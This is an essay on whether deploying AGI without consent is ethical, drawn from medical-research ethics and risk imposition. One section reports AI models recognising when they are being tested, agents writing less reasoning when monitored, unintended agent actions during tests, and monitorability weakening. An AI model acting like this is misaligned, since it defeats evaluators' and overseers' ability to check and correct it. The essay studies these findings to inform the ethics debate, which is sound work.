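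Waivers are fairly unusual in practice. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, a survey of trials that test treatments under everyday conditions, found that 85% reported obtaining consent and 7% reported a waiver or no consent. Many of those without consent gave no proper justification.

Too strict a rule on consent can also do harm. The Keystone study used training and a checklist to prevent catheter infections in Michigan intensive care units. Within three months, infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero. After an anonymous complaint, federal officials decided that the hospitals should have obtained consent from staff and patients, and follow-up stopped. In Britain, by contrast, an ethics committee let researchers send guidance on X-rays to 244 general practices without asking the doctors, and fewer than five of more than 1,000 doctors complained. A defender of AI companies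 could fairly cite Keystone against requiring consent for everything, but Keystone asked doctors to follow procedures already known to be safe, whereas the effects of artificial general intelligence cannot be predicted.

AGI deployment meets the condition on practicability, because no developer could get consent from eight billion people. It fails the condition on minimal risk if premise 1 is true. The Ottawa Statement defines minimal risk as the risks of daily life, including those of a routine medical examination, and a serious effect on everyone exceeds that. A developer could dispute premise 1, though OpenAI would find that difficult after rating Astra "critical" for cybersecurity.

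Staged release complicates the comparison with daily life. If each AI system becomes an ordinary part of life before the next one arrives, the risks of daily life go up with every release. The risk of each release might then look minimal compared with the one before, even though nobody would have called the risk of the whole sequence minimal at the start. Medical ethicists face a similar problem with subjects who live in dangerous places, and some respond by using the daily life of a healthy person in safe surroundings as the baseline. AI would need a similar standard, such as a baseline set at a fixed date.

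Developers could easily copy the part of the waiver that involves telling people what is going on. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* notes that many people want to know whether they are in a study even when researchers do not need their permission, and argues that telling them shows them respect. Informing the bookkeeper would be courteous but would give her no more power to refuse.

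### Emergency research and the PolyHeme trial

The exception closest to deploying AGI without consent allows dangerous research. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a rule allowing researchers to test emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) called the rule a "narrow exception".

The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets strict conditions for research without consent. Patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Their condition must prevent them from consenting, the treatment must have to start before anyone can reach a representative, and researchers must have no reasonable way to identify in advance who will become eligible. Animal and other earlier studies must support the prospect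 that the treatment will directly benefit the patients in the study, not only future patients, and its risks must be reasonable given what researchers know.

Researchers must consult the communities their patients will come from, publish the plans and risks beforehand and the results afterwards, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. While there is still time for the treatment to work, they must try to reach a representative or, failing that, a relative who can object. They must also tell patients who recover that they were enrolled in the trial and may leave it.

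The trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute made by Northfield Laboratories from human haemoglobin, shows that the case for research without consent can depend on the details of a trial's design. PolyHeme carries oxygen and suits every blood type, so it might save people who are bleeding to death far from a supply of blood. Ambulance crews gave injured patients with very low blood pressure either PolyHeme or a salt solution, chosen at random. In hospital, the salt solution group received donated blood as needed, while the PolyHeme group kept receiving PolyHeme, up to six units in the first 12 hours after injury, before getting any blood.

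The ambulance part of the trial fitted the rule well. The patients might die, salt solution cannot carry oxygen, most patients were in no state to discuss a trial, and nobody could know in advance who would be in a car crash. People who objected could ask for a bracelet so that crews would leave them out, but this did not help anyone who had not heard of the trial. Lepley reported for Virginia Commonwealth University that about 50 people in the Richmond area of Virginia opted out.

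The hospital phase was much harder to defend, because donated blood is a satisfactory treatment and the hospitals had it. The bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson made this objection in a 2006 open letter to ethics committees. A later review, *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, explains that the 12-hour limit was supposed to imitate a battlefield or a remote area where blood is unavailable. But the median patient reached hospital in 26 minutes. Patients on PolyHeme went an average of 14.1 hours before a transfusion, compared with 1.5 hours for the others, but this proved little because the protocol didn't allow the PolyHeme patients blood for the first 12 hours. Northfield needed to know whether PolyHeme could keep a wounded soldier alive for half a day. Finding out would benefit soldiers, but the rule requires a benefit to the patients in the trial.

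In *Human polymerized hemoglobin for the treatment of hemorrhagic shock*, Moore, Moore and colleagues (2009) reported no significant difference in deaths within 30 days among the trial's 714 patients at 29 trauma centres. The PolyHeme group had more adverse events, but the researchers concluded that the balance of benefit and risk was favourable when patients need blood and none is available. Imaging Technology News (2007) had relayed an Associated Press report of more heart attacks and deaths in the PolyHeme group. According to *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers*, the trial missed its goal of showing that PolyHeme was at most a set margin worse than standard care. The FDA refused approval in May 2009, and Northfield filed for bankruptcy.

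The hospital phase was wrong whatever its results, because the objection to it already applied before anyone had seen them. A later trial under the same exception avoided the problem. Between 2014 and 2017, air ambulance crews gave some patients plasma, the liquid part of blood, and changed nothing about their care in hospital. The trial again included consultations, public notices and bracelets. Mortality was 9.8 percentage points lower with plasma, according to *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*. Doctors could hardly have discovered this benefit without the exception.

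### AGI deployment under the emergency rule

If releasing AGI counted as research and everyone it affected were a subject, a developer would have a weak case for using the emergency exception.

| Condition | AGI deployment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects face a threat to life, and existing treatments are unsatisfactory | Fails for most people | Most people are not dying of something AGI might cure |
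| Subjects' medical condition prevents consent | Fails | Nearly all adults are able to say yes or no |
| Treatment must start before anyone can reach a representative | Fails | Developers choose their release dates |
| Researchers cannot identify subjects in advance | Fails | The subjects are everyone |
| Subjects may benefit directly | Unclear | Many people might gain, but others could lose their jobs |
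| Risks are reasonable given what researchers know | Unclear | Nobody has a reliable figure for the worst risks |
| The study is impracticable without a waiver | Meets | No developer could ask eight billion people |
| Researchers consult communities | Unclear | A developer could consult some people, but hardly every community |
| Researchers disclose plans, risks and results | Partly meets | Developers publish some test results but not all |
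| An independent committee monitors the data | Unclear | It depends on how much access the developer gives outsiders |
| Subjects can leave when they learn of the study | Fails | Bystanders have no way out |

The rule allowing research without consent was written for emergency medicine, so failing its conditions does not by itself make a deployment unethical. A new bus timetable would fail most of them, and nobody would call it unethical. But a developer whose risky deployment fails them cannot justify it by comparing it with emergency medicine, and has to find some other justification.

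The developer could also reply to the stronger form of the consent argument that if nobody can comprehend AGI, all of humanity is in the position of an unconscious patient. Doctors treat unconscious patients who are bleeding, even though they cannot consent, and decide how based on what would be best for them. Yampolskiy's "never" therefore does not follow from medical practice, where the impossibility of consent is not automatically a reason to do nothing.

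This reply has some force, but the comparison is limited. The unconscious patient has no opinion at the time, whereas the bookkeeper may have a firm one, and she can refuse without understanding AGI. Under the emergency rule, refusals carry weight even when patients cannot consent, whether expressed by a bracelet or by a relative. The rule is also meant for cases where waiting would probably kill the patient. Some people dying of incurable diseases might say the same about waiting for AGI, but they can speak for themselves, and their agreement would not cover the bookkeeper.

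A developer could appear to meet the consultation condition more easily than any other. Steel notes that the FDA requires researchers to consider what communities tell them, but not to follow it. Consultation can still be risky for researchers. In the early 2000s, researchers consulted people about planned trials of an HIV prevention drug in Cambodia and Cameroon. In Cambodia, participants left the meetings feeling stonewalled about insurance after the trial, and in Cameroon, activists felt shut out. Some of the complaints were reasonable, while others came from rumours, including one that the drug contained HIV. Both governments cancelled the trials. An AI company that seriously consulted the public would have to expect both reasonable and unfounded fears, and decide beforehand what it would do if the public said no.

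### Whole villages and the people who speak for them

A technology release often looks more like a cluster trial, which assigns whole groups to an intervention, than a drug trial. If researchers run an anti-smoking campaign on a town's radio stations, everyone in town may hear it, including visitors, and the researchers cannot ask them all first. The Ottawa Statement still requires consent from participants unless the research is not feasible without a waiver and also poses no more than minimal risk. The size of the group can satisfy only the first condition. The guidelines also warn that assigning whole groups does not let researchers avoid the need for consent.

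Researchers have often dealt with this difficulty by asking a gatekeeper, such as a mayor, a head teacher or a hospital director. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* (Gallo, Weijer and colleagues, 2012) found wide variation in what gatekeepers did. In a Canadian trial of an exercise programme, teachers accepted the programme on behalf of their pupils, whether or not the parents had agreed to have their children evaluated. British guidelines allowed gatekeepers to enter a group into a trial, although they described this as not "truly equivalent" to individual consent.

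Gallo and colleagues rejected the practice of letting gatekeepers, such as mayors, consent for individuals. In ordinary medicine, someone consents for a patient who cannot decide, and usually knows that patient well. A mayor's constituents can decide for themselves, and the mayor has never met most of them. The Ottawa Statement therefore says that gatekeepers should not consent on behalf of individuals. They may give permission for the group or organisation if they have legitimate authority to do so. For example, a head teacher can decide whether the school has enough staff for a trial, but the participants must still be asked for their consent.

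By this standard, the director of the bookkeeper's hospital could let AGI into the hospital, but that would not count as consent on behalf of its patients. Sam Altman is not even a gatekeeper for the bookkeeper, because his authority over OpenAI gives him no authority over people in Lisbon. A government has a better claim, though Gallo and colleagues would ask whether the people affected are broadly satisfied with it making that kind of decision.

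The Ottawa Statement is being revised, but as of January 2026 the update had not been published. Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement*, reviewed 53 publications and identified 24 gaps, including three about gatekeepers and four about consent. One dispute is whether researchers may waive consent just to make a trial more like ordinary practice.

Practice is looser than the guidelines. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) examined stepped-wedge trials, in which every group eventually gets the treatment but at different times, much as a company might release a product country by country. Of the trials that reported on patients' consent, almost half had waived it or not obtained it, and many gave no clear reason. That medicine does not always follow its own rules would be a poor reason for an AI company to break them.

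### Permission from a community as well as from individuals

In 2000 Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed giving communities protections of their own. Genetic research was part of the background. A study of breast cancer genes in Ashkenazi Jews can keep every volunteer anonymous and still lead people to think that Ashkenazi Jews in general are prone to the disease, and to discriminate against them. The volunteers can accept this risk for themselves, but not for other Ashkenazi Jews.

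In *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, Weijer and Emanuel (2000) set out five steps for matching protections to communities. Researchers would identify the relevant characteristics of communities, sort communities into types by those characteristics, list the possible protections, work out which characteristics each protection depends on, and then assign protections to each type. Some communities would be consulted and have the right to give or refuse consent, others would only be consulted, and others would need nothing extra. Asking for a community's consent makes sense only if it has a legitimate political authority that can bind its members, such as a legislature or a tribal council.

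An authority's consent is not meant to replace that of individuals. If the authority refuses, the study cannot take place there, and if it agrees, researchers may begin asking individuals. In a trial of breastfeeding education in India, for example, researchers got permission from health officials and community leaders before they approached any participants. A company that treated a government's approval as everyone's consent would therefore be using a protection meant to supplement individual consent as a reason to skip it.

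However, the Ashkenazi Jews who did not volunteer never gave individual consent, and Weijer and Emanuel did not require it. The only protection offered to them was protection of their community. The bookkeeper is more like them than like the volunteers, so the proposal supports giving her community a say, but not the claim that she must consent individually.

It is not obvious which community that is. Steel discusses a French trial that gave gay men an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections. The trial might have affected gay men outside it by changing infection rates or making bacteria resistant to the drug. But resistant bacteria would also affect everyone else who is sexually active, and Steel found no natural boundary for the affected group. He wrote that, taken literally, the people who might be affected include "nearly every living and future person". That sounds like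 an exaggeration in medicine, but for AGI it is roughly premise 1. Humanity has no legislature that could give permission under Weijer and Emanuel's scheme.

Steel thinks that researchers who obey the law of a functioning democracy already have its community's permission, but this is harder to apply to a technology whose effects cross borders. He compares a community whose government cannot represent it to an unconscious patient who arrives at hospital without friends or family. Researchers may sometimes proceed without such a community's permission, as with a study in Burkina Faso of roof coatings that keep houses cool, because hardly anyone objects to a cooler house. But if the research touches on people's values and researchers are unsure whether a fair democratic process would accept it, Steel considers that a strong reason not to proceed. Whether people want machines to do most of the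 world's intellectual work is surely a question of this kind.

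## Whether people can consent to effects that nobody can predict

Premises 1 and 5 of the consent argument concern effects that nobody can predict, and premise 4, the comprehension condition, requires people to understand what they agree to. How well these three premises fit together depends on what is unpredictable about AGI.

At least four things about a system might be unpredictable. Its acts are the particular things it does, such as the sentences it writes or the moves it plays. Its capabilities are what it could do if it tried. Its goals are the ends it pursues, which may differ from those its developer intended. Its effects on society are what happens to wages, elections or wars once many people use it.

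Someone can know a lot about one of these and little about another. The programmers who wrote the first spreadsheets knew exactly what their software would do with a column of figures, but could not have said how it would change the demand for bookkeepers. Conversely, a manager can't predict the wording of any email a new employee will write, but may still have a fair idea of how the department will run.

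### The proof and the chess game

Yampolskiy's proof is about the acts of a superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

The proof rules out only the ability to predict every decision, which is why Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can predict them "precisely and consistently". He allows that people can still do better than chance. A club player, for example, can often tell that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen without being able to play as well as she does. The limit isn't specific to superior intelligence, since two club players of equal strength can't predict all of each other's moves either.

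Yampolskiy also draws on two ideas from computer science. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will produce a particular output. According to Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program they designed to be checked. But developers train today's AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so in practice they learn what a system does mostly by running it.

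People can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict the actions that lead to it. The makers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would choose. They expected it to try to win, and it won. Yampolskiy quotes contributors to the website Arbital, who wrote that as a program becomes more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final result.

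A person deciding whether to accept AGI needs to know roughly how things would turn out, not every step on the way. The consent argument therefore depends on the outcomes being unpredictable, and a proof that AGI's acts are unpredictable does not show that its outcomes are.

However, the chess forecast depends on conditions that might not hold for AGI. The rules define winning, everyone knows that the machine is trying to win, and people can judge its strength from its earlier games. If nobody knew whether the machine was trying to win, to prolong the game or to lose, its skill would make the result harder to predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes as a critic of unpredictability, thought that people might predict a world run by superintelligent machines in some detail if they could work out what values those machines would have. If he is right, the unpredictability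 of AGI's goals matters most.

Yampolskiy thinks a rough forecast is not enough, partly because a much smarter system could use means that nobody has thought of. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares people to squirrels, which might list the ways of killing that squirrels know but would never think of the methods available to humans. He also objects to tolerating even rare mistakes. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where the possible effects are existential. Forecasts that are right 99 times out of 100, though excellent for chess, are inadequate for a machine that could end human life the one time they are wrong.

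That is a good argument for caution, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can comprehend what would happen. Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts the chance that AGI will destroy civilisation at 99.99% or more, and Yampolskiy said that he saw no good long-term outcome for humanity if anyone builds general superintelligence. Someone this confident has predicted the outcome, at least in outline, and that outcome is easy to understand. Deployment would then be wrong for the same reason as jumping the opening bridge, whether or not people can consent to unknown effects.

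Yampolskiy could answer that he predicts disaster without knowing what form it will take. On the same podcast he distinguished a future in which everyone is dead, one in which everyone wishes they were, and one in which machines do every job and people have lost whatever gave their lives meaning. He also imagined people living on like animals in a zoo, safe but deciding nothing. A person might accept a sizeable risk of one of these outcomes and almost none of another. So even a confident forecast of disaster can leave out much of what someone would want to know before agreeing.

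### What forecasters and testers can find out

Yampolskiy's proof does not show whether people can actually foresee a system's capabilities, goals and effects. Recent evidence is mixed and differs among the three.

General progress in capabilities has been fairly easy to forecast. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and extending the line from there would have given a forecast of about 169 for November 2026.

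Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that this was above the earlier trend but warned that it was just one data point. At 14 points a year, an error of five points means that the model reached that score about four months early, which is a small error by the standards of economic forecasting.

But the trend has changed before. Epoch AI found that progress on the index accelerated by about 90% in April 2024, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would now be far too low. The relative capabilities of existing models are also somewhat uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

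A model's high score on an index is a poor guide to how useful it will be in an office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An employer who relied on the index alone could easily have dismissed people too early.

Predicting which particular abilities a new model will have is harder still. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that nobody can reliably foresee some capabilities before they appear. A recent jump in mathematical ability fits his view. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that Astra solved problems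 that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had managed only problems that take about six minutes.

This ability matters because supervisors check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. In May 2026 AISI correctly predicted that the conditions this oversight depends on would weaken, but it underestimated how fast some of them would. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found many of them weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

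A model's goals are the hardest thing to establish. Testers mostly infer them from its behaviour, which is sound only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. It may have behaved just as it would have otherwise, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI has also found that its agents write down much less of their reasoning when told they are being monitored.

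The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, took a similar view of testing in general. It concluded that test results before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform or what risks it will pose in the world, and that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use. Dangerous abilities might therefore go unnoticed until after deployment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

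None of this shows that current models have bad goals. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned", meaning that their goals mostly match what their developers intend, but that he was very worried about future ones. Someone can hold both opinions only if they think current models are an uncertain guide to future ones, which is close to what premise 1 requires.

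In 2026, AI agents at several organisations took actions during tests that their operators had not intended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this happened in one of AISI's own tests. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the harm was foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

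Critics of AI companies can endorse both this allegation and premise 1 without contradiction if they are careful about what was foreseeable. Courts have long distinguished the kind of harm from the way it comes about. In a 1963 Scottish case, workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have expected an explosion, but held the workmen's employer liable because anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child. Similarly, a developer might be unable to predict which computers its agents would break into, or how, but still be able to foresee that they might break into some.

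But a company can disclose whatever it can foresee. A strong argument that AI companies should have foreseen a particular harm therefore weakens the argument that nobody could have explained that harm to the public beforehand.

Effects on society are probably the least predictable of the four, because they depend on what millions of people and firms do with a system. Some rough forecasts are still possible. In a test by Epoch, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. Bogaart and colleagues expect more such attacks as stronger models of this type become available. They are very likely right, but they could not predict how many attacks there will be or who will be attacked.

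Premise 1 therefore looks true in a qualified form. Nobody can give reliable odds on the most serious effects of AGI, because those effects depend on its goals and on how whole societies respond, and people know too little about either. This is deep uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes or their probabilities are unknown. But people are not totally ignorant, since they can name several of the outcomes and say something about which way things are heading. Premises 4 and 5 depend on whether that is enough for consent.

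### The first men to take TGN1412

The first person to take a new drug cannknow what it will do. In March 2006 eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London. The drug was an antibody that stimulated certain immune cells, and its German developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it against leukaemia and diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Each man was to receive about £2,000. Their consent forms stated that nobody had taken the drug before and described possible side effects.

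Six of the men received the drug, at ten-minute intervals, and two received a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within about 90 minutes the six had headaches, fever and severe pain, and within a day they were all in intensive care with failing organs. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

The British regulator found no contamination or dosing error and concluded that the drug had acted on people in a way nobody had predicted. Researchers later discovered a likely reason why the monkeys had been a poor guide. The antibody attaches to a molecule that those monkeys lack on some of the immune cells it activates in people.

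Read strictly, premises 4 and 5 imply that the men never consented, since they could not comprehend an effect that nobody had foreseen. The same would be true of volunteers in every first human trial, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong. Very few people believe this. After the disaster, an expert group led by the medical scientist Gordon Duff recommended lower starting doses for such drugs and longer gaps between dosing one volunteer and the next. If consent to unforeseen effects were impossible, the group should have recommended that doctors stop giving new drugs to people, but it did not.

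The group's recommendations also show that the researchers could have planned for a possible reaction even if they could not have predicted it, which makes "nobody predicted it" a weaker excuse. A more cautious calculation, based on how strongly the antibody would act on human cells, would have produced a much lower starting dose. A longer gap between injections would have allowed the doctors to stop after the first man fell ill.

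A defender of premise 4 could reasonably say that the men understood that they were taking a drug and that drugs can injure people, which was the essential point. If so, a person can comprehend a proposal well enough to consent to it while knowing only the general kind of harm involved. By that standard, a few sentences about lost jobs, crime and possible extinction would let people comprehend the proposal to deploy AGI, unless those sentences omit something that "this drug might injure you" conveys.

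### Blood samples and studies nobody has designed

Perhaps they leave out the range of things that might happen. Medicine also uses broad consent, in which people agree to a general type of future research, under stated rules, without a description of each project. Between 2006 and 2010, about 500,000 people in Britain gave this kind of consent when they gave blood, urine and saliva to UK Biobank, a store of samples for health research. They did not know which studies would use their samples, because in most cases nobody had thought of those studies yet.

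People have argued for decades about whether broad consent is informed. Critics think donors can't give informed consent to research without knowing what it is. The bioethicist Mats Hansson and colleagues replied in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2006 that broad consent is valid if the biobank handles personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics committee approves every new study. On this view, a donor needs to understand the arrangement under which other people will choose future studies, but not the studies themselves.

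This helps a defender of AI companies, because it shows that people can consent to an open-ended process. A developer might say that although nobody can describe everything AGI will do, the company can describe the rules it will follow as it finds out. But the developer would have difficulty matching Hansson's conditions. UK Biobank can destroy a donor's remaining samples if she asks. The nature of a blood sample also limits its possible uses, and the worst that is likely to happen to the donor is a breach of privacy or a study she objects to.

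Even those limited harms can be serious. Around 1990, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. The Havasupai had a high rate of diabetes and believed the research was about that disease, but the consent form referred more generally to the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia, an idea that contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 of its members and returned the blood.

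The Havasupai could have understood each of these studies, and many would have refused to take part. They complained that the consent form was broad enough to cover things they had never been asked about. Asking people to consent to a vague description of AGI risks the same problem. If the description covers every possible outcome, people can sign it without having considered the outcomes they would most object to.

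### O'Neill on what consent is for

Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher who has written on trust and medical ethics, explains more generally why broad descriptions cause problems. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), she points out that people consent to a proposal as it is described to them. A person may agree to a procedure that they would have refused if it had been described differently. Agreeing to something also does not mean agreeing to all of its consequences, even the inevitable ones.

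At Alder Hey hospital in Liverpool, some parents had signed forms that allowed doctors to keep "tissue" from their dead children. In 1999 they discovered that the hospital had kept whole organs. A pathologist might say that a heart is tissue, but the parents had not agreed to let anyone keep a heart.

O'Neill thinks that doctors cannot tell patients everything, because any description leaves something out, and that long forms make things worse by overwhelming people with detail. In her view, consent matters because it gives people some assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced them. Doctors can provide that assurance by giving patients a limited amount of accurate information, making it easy for them to ask for more, and letting them change their minds.

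This counts against the strict version of premise 4. If O'Neill is right, ordinary patients validly consent to operations without understanding everything that matters about them. The fact that nobody fully understands AGI would then not by itself show that people cannot consent to its deployment.

But an AI company could fail to meet the standards in her account. A company that plays down a risk its own staff take seriously has deceived people, no matter how many of them consent. People who are told the truth about AGI but cannot withdraw their consent after its release lack one of the two things that make up for incomplete information.

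O'Neill later developed the idea with Neil Manson in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They treat consent as a waiver. People normally have a claim against being cut open, and a patient who agrees to surgery waives that claim for a particular surgeon and purpose. She keeps all her other claims, so the surgeon may not also remove a healthy kidney.

On this account, a patient has to understand how far the waiver extends, but she can be quite ignorant about what will happen within those limits. The men who took TGN1412 could not foresee what it would do to them, but they knew they were allowing certain doctors to inject one substance and take measurements for a certain period. But if a developer asked the bookkeeper in Lisbon to consent to the deployment of AGI, it would be hard to say which claims she would be waiving. They might include her claim not to have her savings stolen,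 her claim to a say in how her country is governed, or her claim not to be killed.

This seems to be the best way to defend premise 4. It requires people to understand the limits of what they are permitting, which they could do for an experimental drug but not for a technology that has no agreed limits. A developer could therefore make consent possible without predicting the system's effects, by fixing the limits in advance, if it had some way of keeping the system within them.

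### Paul on experiences that change what people want

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale University, describes a kind of ignorance that better forecasting would not remove. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences teach people things they cannot learn any other way. Someone who has never tasted a durian, a pungent Asian fruit, can read about it for years without learning what it tastes like. Experiences can also change what a person cares about. Having a child commonly does both.

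Paul thinks this creates a problem for rational choice. According to the standard theory, a person deciding whether to have a child should work out how good each possible outcome would be for her and how likely it is, then choose the option with the best prospects. But she can't work out how good parenthood would be for her without knowing what it would be like, and she can't know that until she is a parent. Having the child may also change her preferences, and it is unclear whether she should judge by her current preferences or her later ones. Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, instead of pretending to know whether they would enjoy it.

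A world with AGI might well be transformative in both ways. Yampolskiy worries that people who lose their work will also lose what gave their lives meaning. Someone who has worked for thirty years can try to imagine a life in which nobody needs her to do anything, but she might find it much better or much worse than she expects. Her grandchildren, who had never worked, might not understand why people worried about losing their jobs. It is unclear whose opinion should count.

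Critics of Paul reply that prospective parents can learn a good deal by asking other parents whether they are glad they had children. Paul answers that those reports do not reveal what parenthood will be like for a particular person. Whoever is right about parenthood, the critics' advice is less useful for AGI, because no society has lived with it.

Still, Paul's argument is about whether a choice can be rational in the standard way, and it does not imply that the choice is invalid. A couple can consent to fertility treatment although neither of them has been a parent, and a deaf adult can consent to an implant that will let her hear for the first time. If people could not consent to transformative choices, doctors would have to refuse both treatments. So Paul gives people a reason to be humble about what they want from AGI, but her argument does not establish premise 5.

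One part of her argument does count against AI companies. If an experience changes people's preferences, their approval afterwards is poor evidence that it was right to impose it. So a developer that releases AGI without asking cannot justify the release by pointing out, a generation later, that people seem happy with the result. They might be happy only because AGI changed what makes them happy.

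### Accepting a gamble

Someone who rejects the strict version of premise 4 can argue that people can consent to a gamble as long as they know it is one. If a developer says that nobody knows what AGI will do, that it may cure diseases or kill everyone, and that experts disagree about the odds, it has concealed nothing. A listener who understands this and agrees has given real consent, even though she understands only that nobody knows the effects, not what they will be.

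People often accept risks without reliable odds, as when they marry, emigrate or join an army. Friends may think them foolish but rarely say that they did not consent. It would be patronising to tell a competent adult that she may bet on roulette but may not emigrate, because only roulette has known odds. The TGN1412 volunteers made this kind of decision, as does everyone who takes an experimental drug.

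This reply refutes the claim that ignorance always rules out consent. A person who is told that nobody can predict the effects is agreeing to a chance of unknown effects rather than to a particular set of effects, and she can understand that chance without knowing what the effects will be. So even if premise 5 is true, it does not follow that nobody can consent to deployment.

Disclosure still has to include what is known. A clinical trial's consent form mentions unknown risks after several pages on the dose, the animal studies, the procedures and the known side effects. No ethics committee would approve a form that said only "anything might happen", and a volunteer who signed it would have little understanding of what they had agreed to. A developer that wanted people to accept the unknown risks of AGI would have to tell them what it did know, including whatever its staff feared and its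 tests had failed to rule out.

The more serious reply is that volunteers accept unknown risks on limited terms. The drug tested at Northwick Park could injure the six men who received it, but it could not spread to the rest of London. A protocol fixed the dose, the procedures and the length of the trial, and doctors could change it or stop the trial. The protocol was badly designed, but because there was one, investigators could identify its flaws and regulators could require something better. Each man could also have read the consent form and refused to take part.

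Deploying AGI does not reliably give people any of these. Nobody has shown how to confine its effects to those who accept them. A developer might present staged release as a kind of protocol, but the developer writes it, can change it when a competitor gets ahead, and does not have to promise to stop. The bookkeeper still cannot refuse or withdraw.

The volunteers' limits also made their ignorance easier to accept. If a person can lose only what she has chosen to stake, not knowing the odds is mainly her own concern. The less limited the possible loss, the more she needs to know about the odds before her consent shows much about what she is willing to bear. A man might sensibly put £10 into a machine he doesn't understand. If he and everyone else in his street could lose their houses, they would all want to see how the machine worked.

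This rejoinder is convincing, but it changes the consent argument. The objection to AGI is now that the people affected would be accepting a gamble with no agreed limits, no protocol that binds the developer and no way to stay out, rather than that nobody can comprehend unpredictable effects. Those conditions depend on how companies deploy AI systems, and a company or government could in principle change them, for instance by confining a system to a closed setting with volunteers. Yampolskiy's "never" would follow only if nobody could ever supply such limits for a system smarter than people. He believes that too, but it is a claim about controlling machines, and he would have to establish it separately from the ethics of consent.

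## When people may be exposed to a risk they have not accepted

A critic who drops premise 2 can still object to risk imposition, which means exposing someone to a chance of harm they have not accepted. But people impose risks on each other all the time, and few people think every such risk requires consent.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how likely an action must be to kill someone before it violates their rights. If any increase in the risk violates them, nobody may drive a car in a town where someone else lives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out. If only actual harm does, a man who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins it and pulls the trigger while aiming at a sleeping stranger has done nothing wrong the five times out of six that the gun doesn't fire. A plausible rule has to permit driving and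 forbid what the man with the revolver does.

### Eight thousand expected deaths

If releasing an AGI system gave each of the world's 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. Häggström made this calculation for GPT-5 and called the result "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

Two very different releases can have the same expected toll of 8,000 deaths. If the risks are independent, as they might be if the system occasionally gave one patient fatal medical advice, the number of deaths will almost certainly fall between 7,500 and 8,500, though nobody can predict who will die. If everyone shares a single risk, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the system kills all 8 billion people, and otherwise nobody dies.

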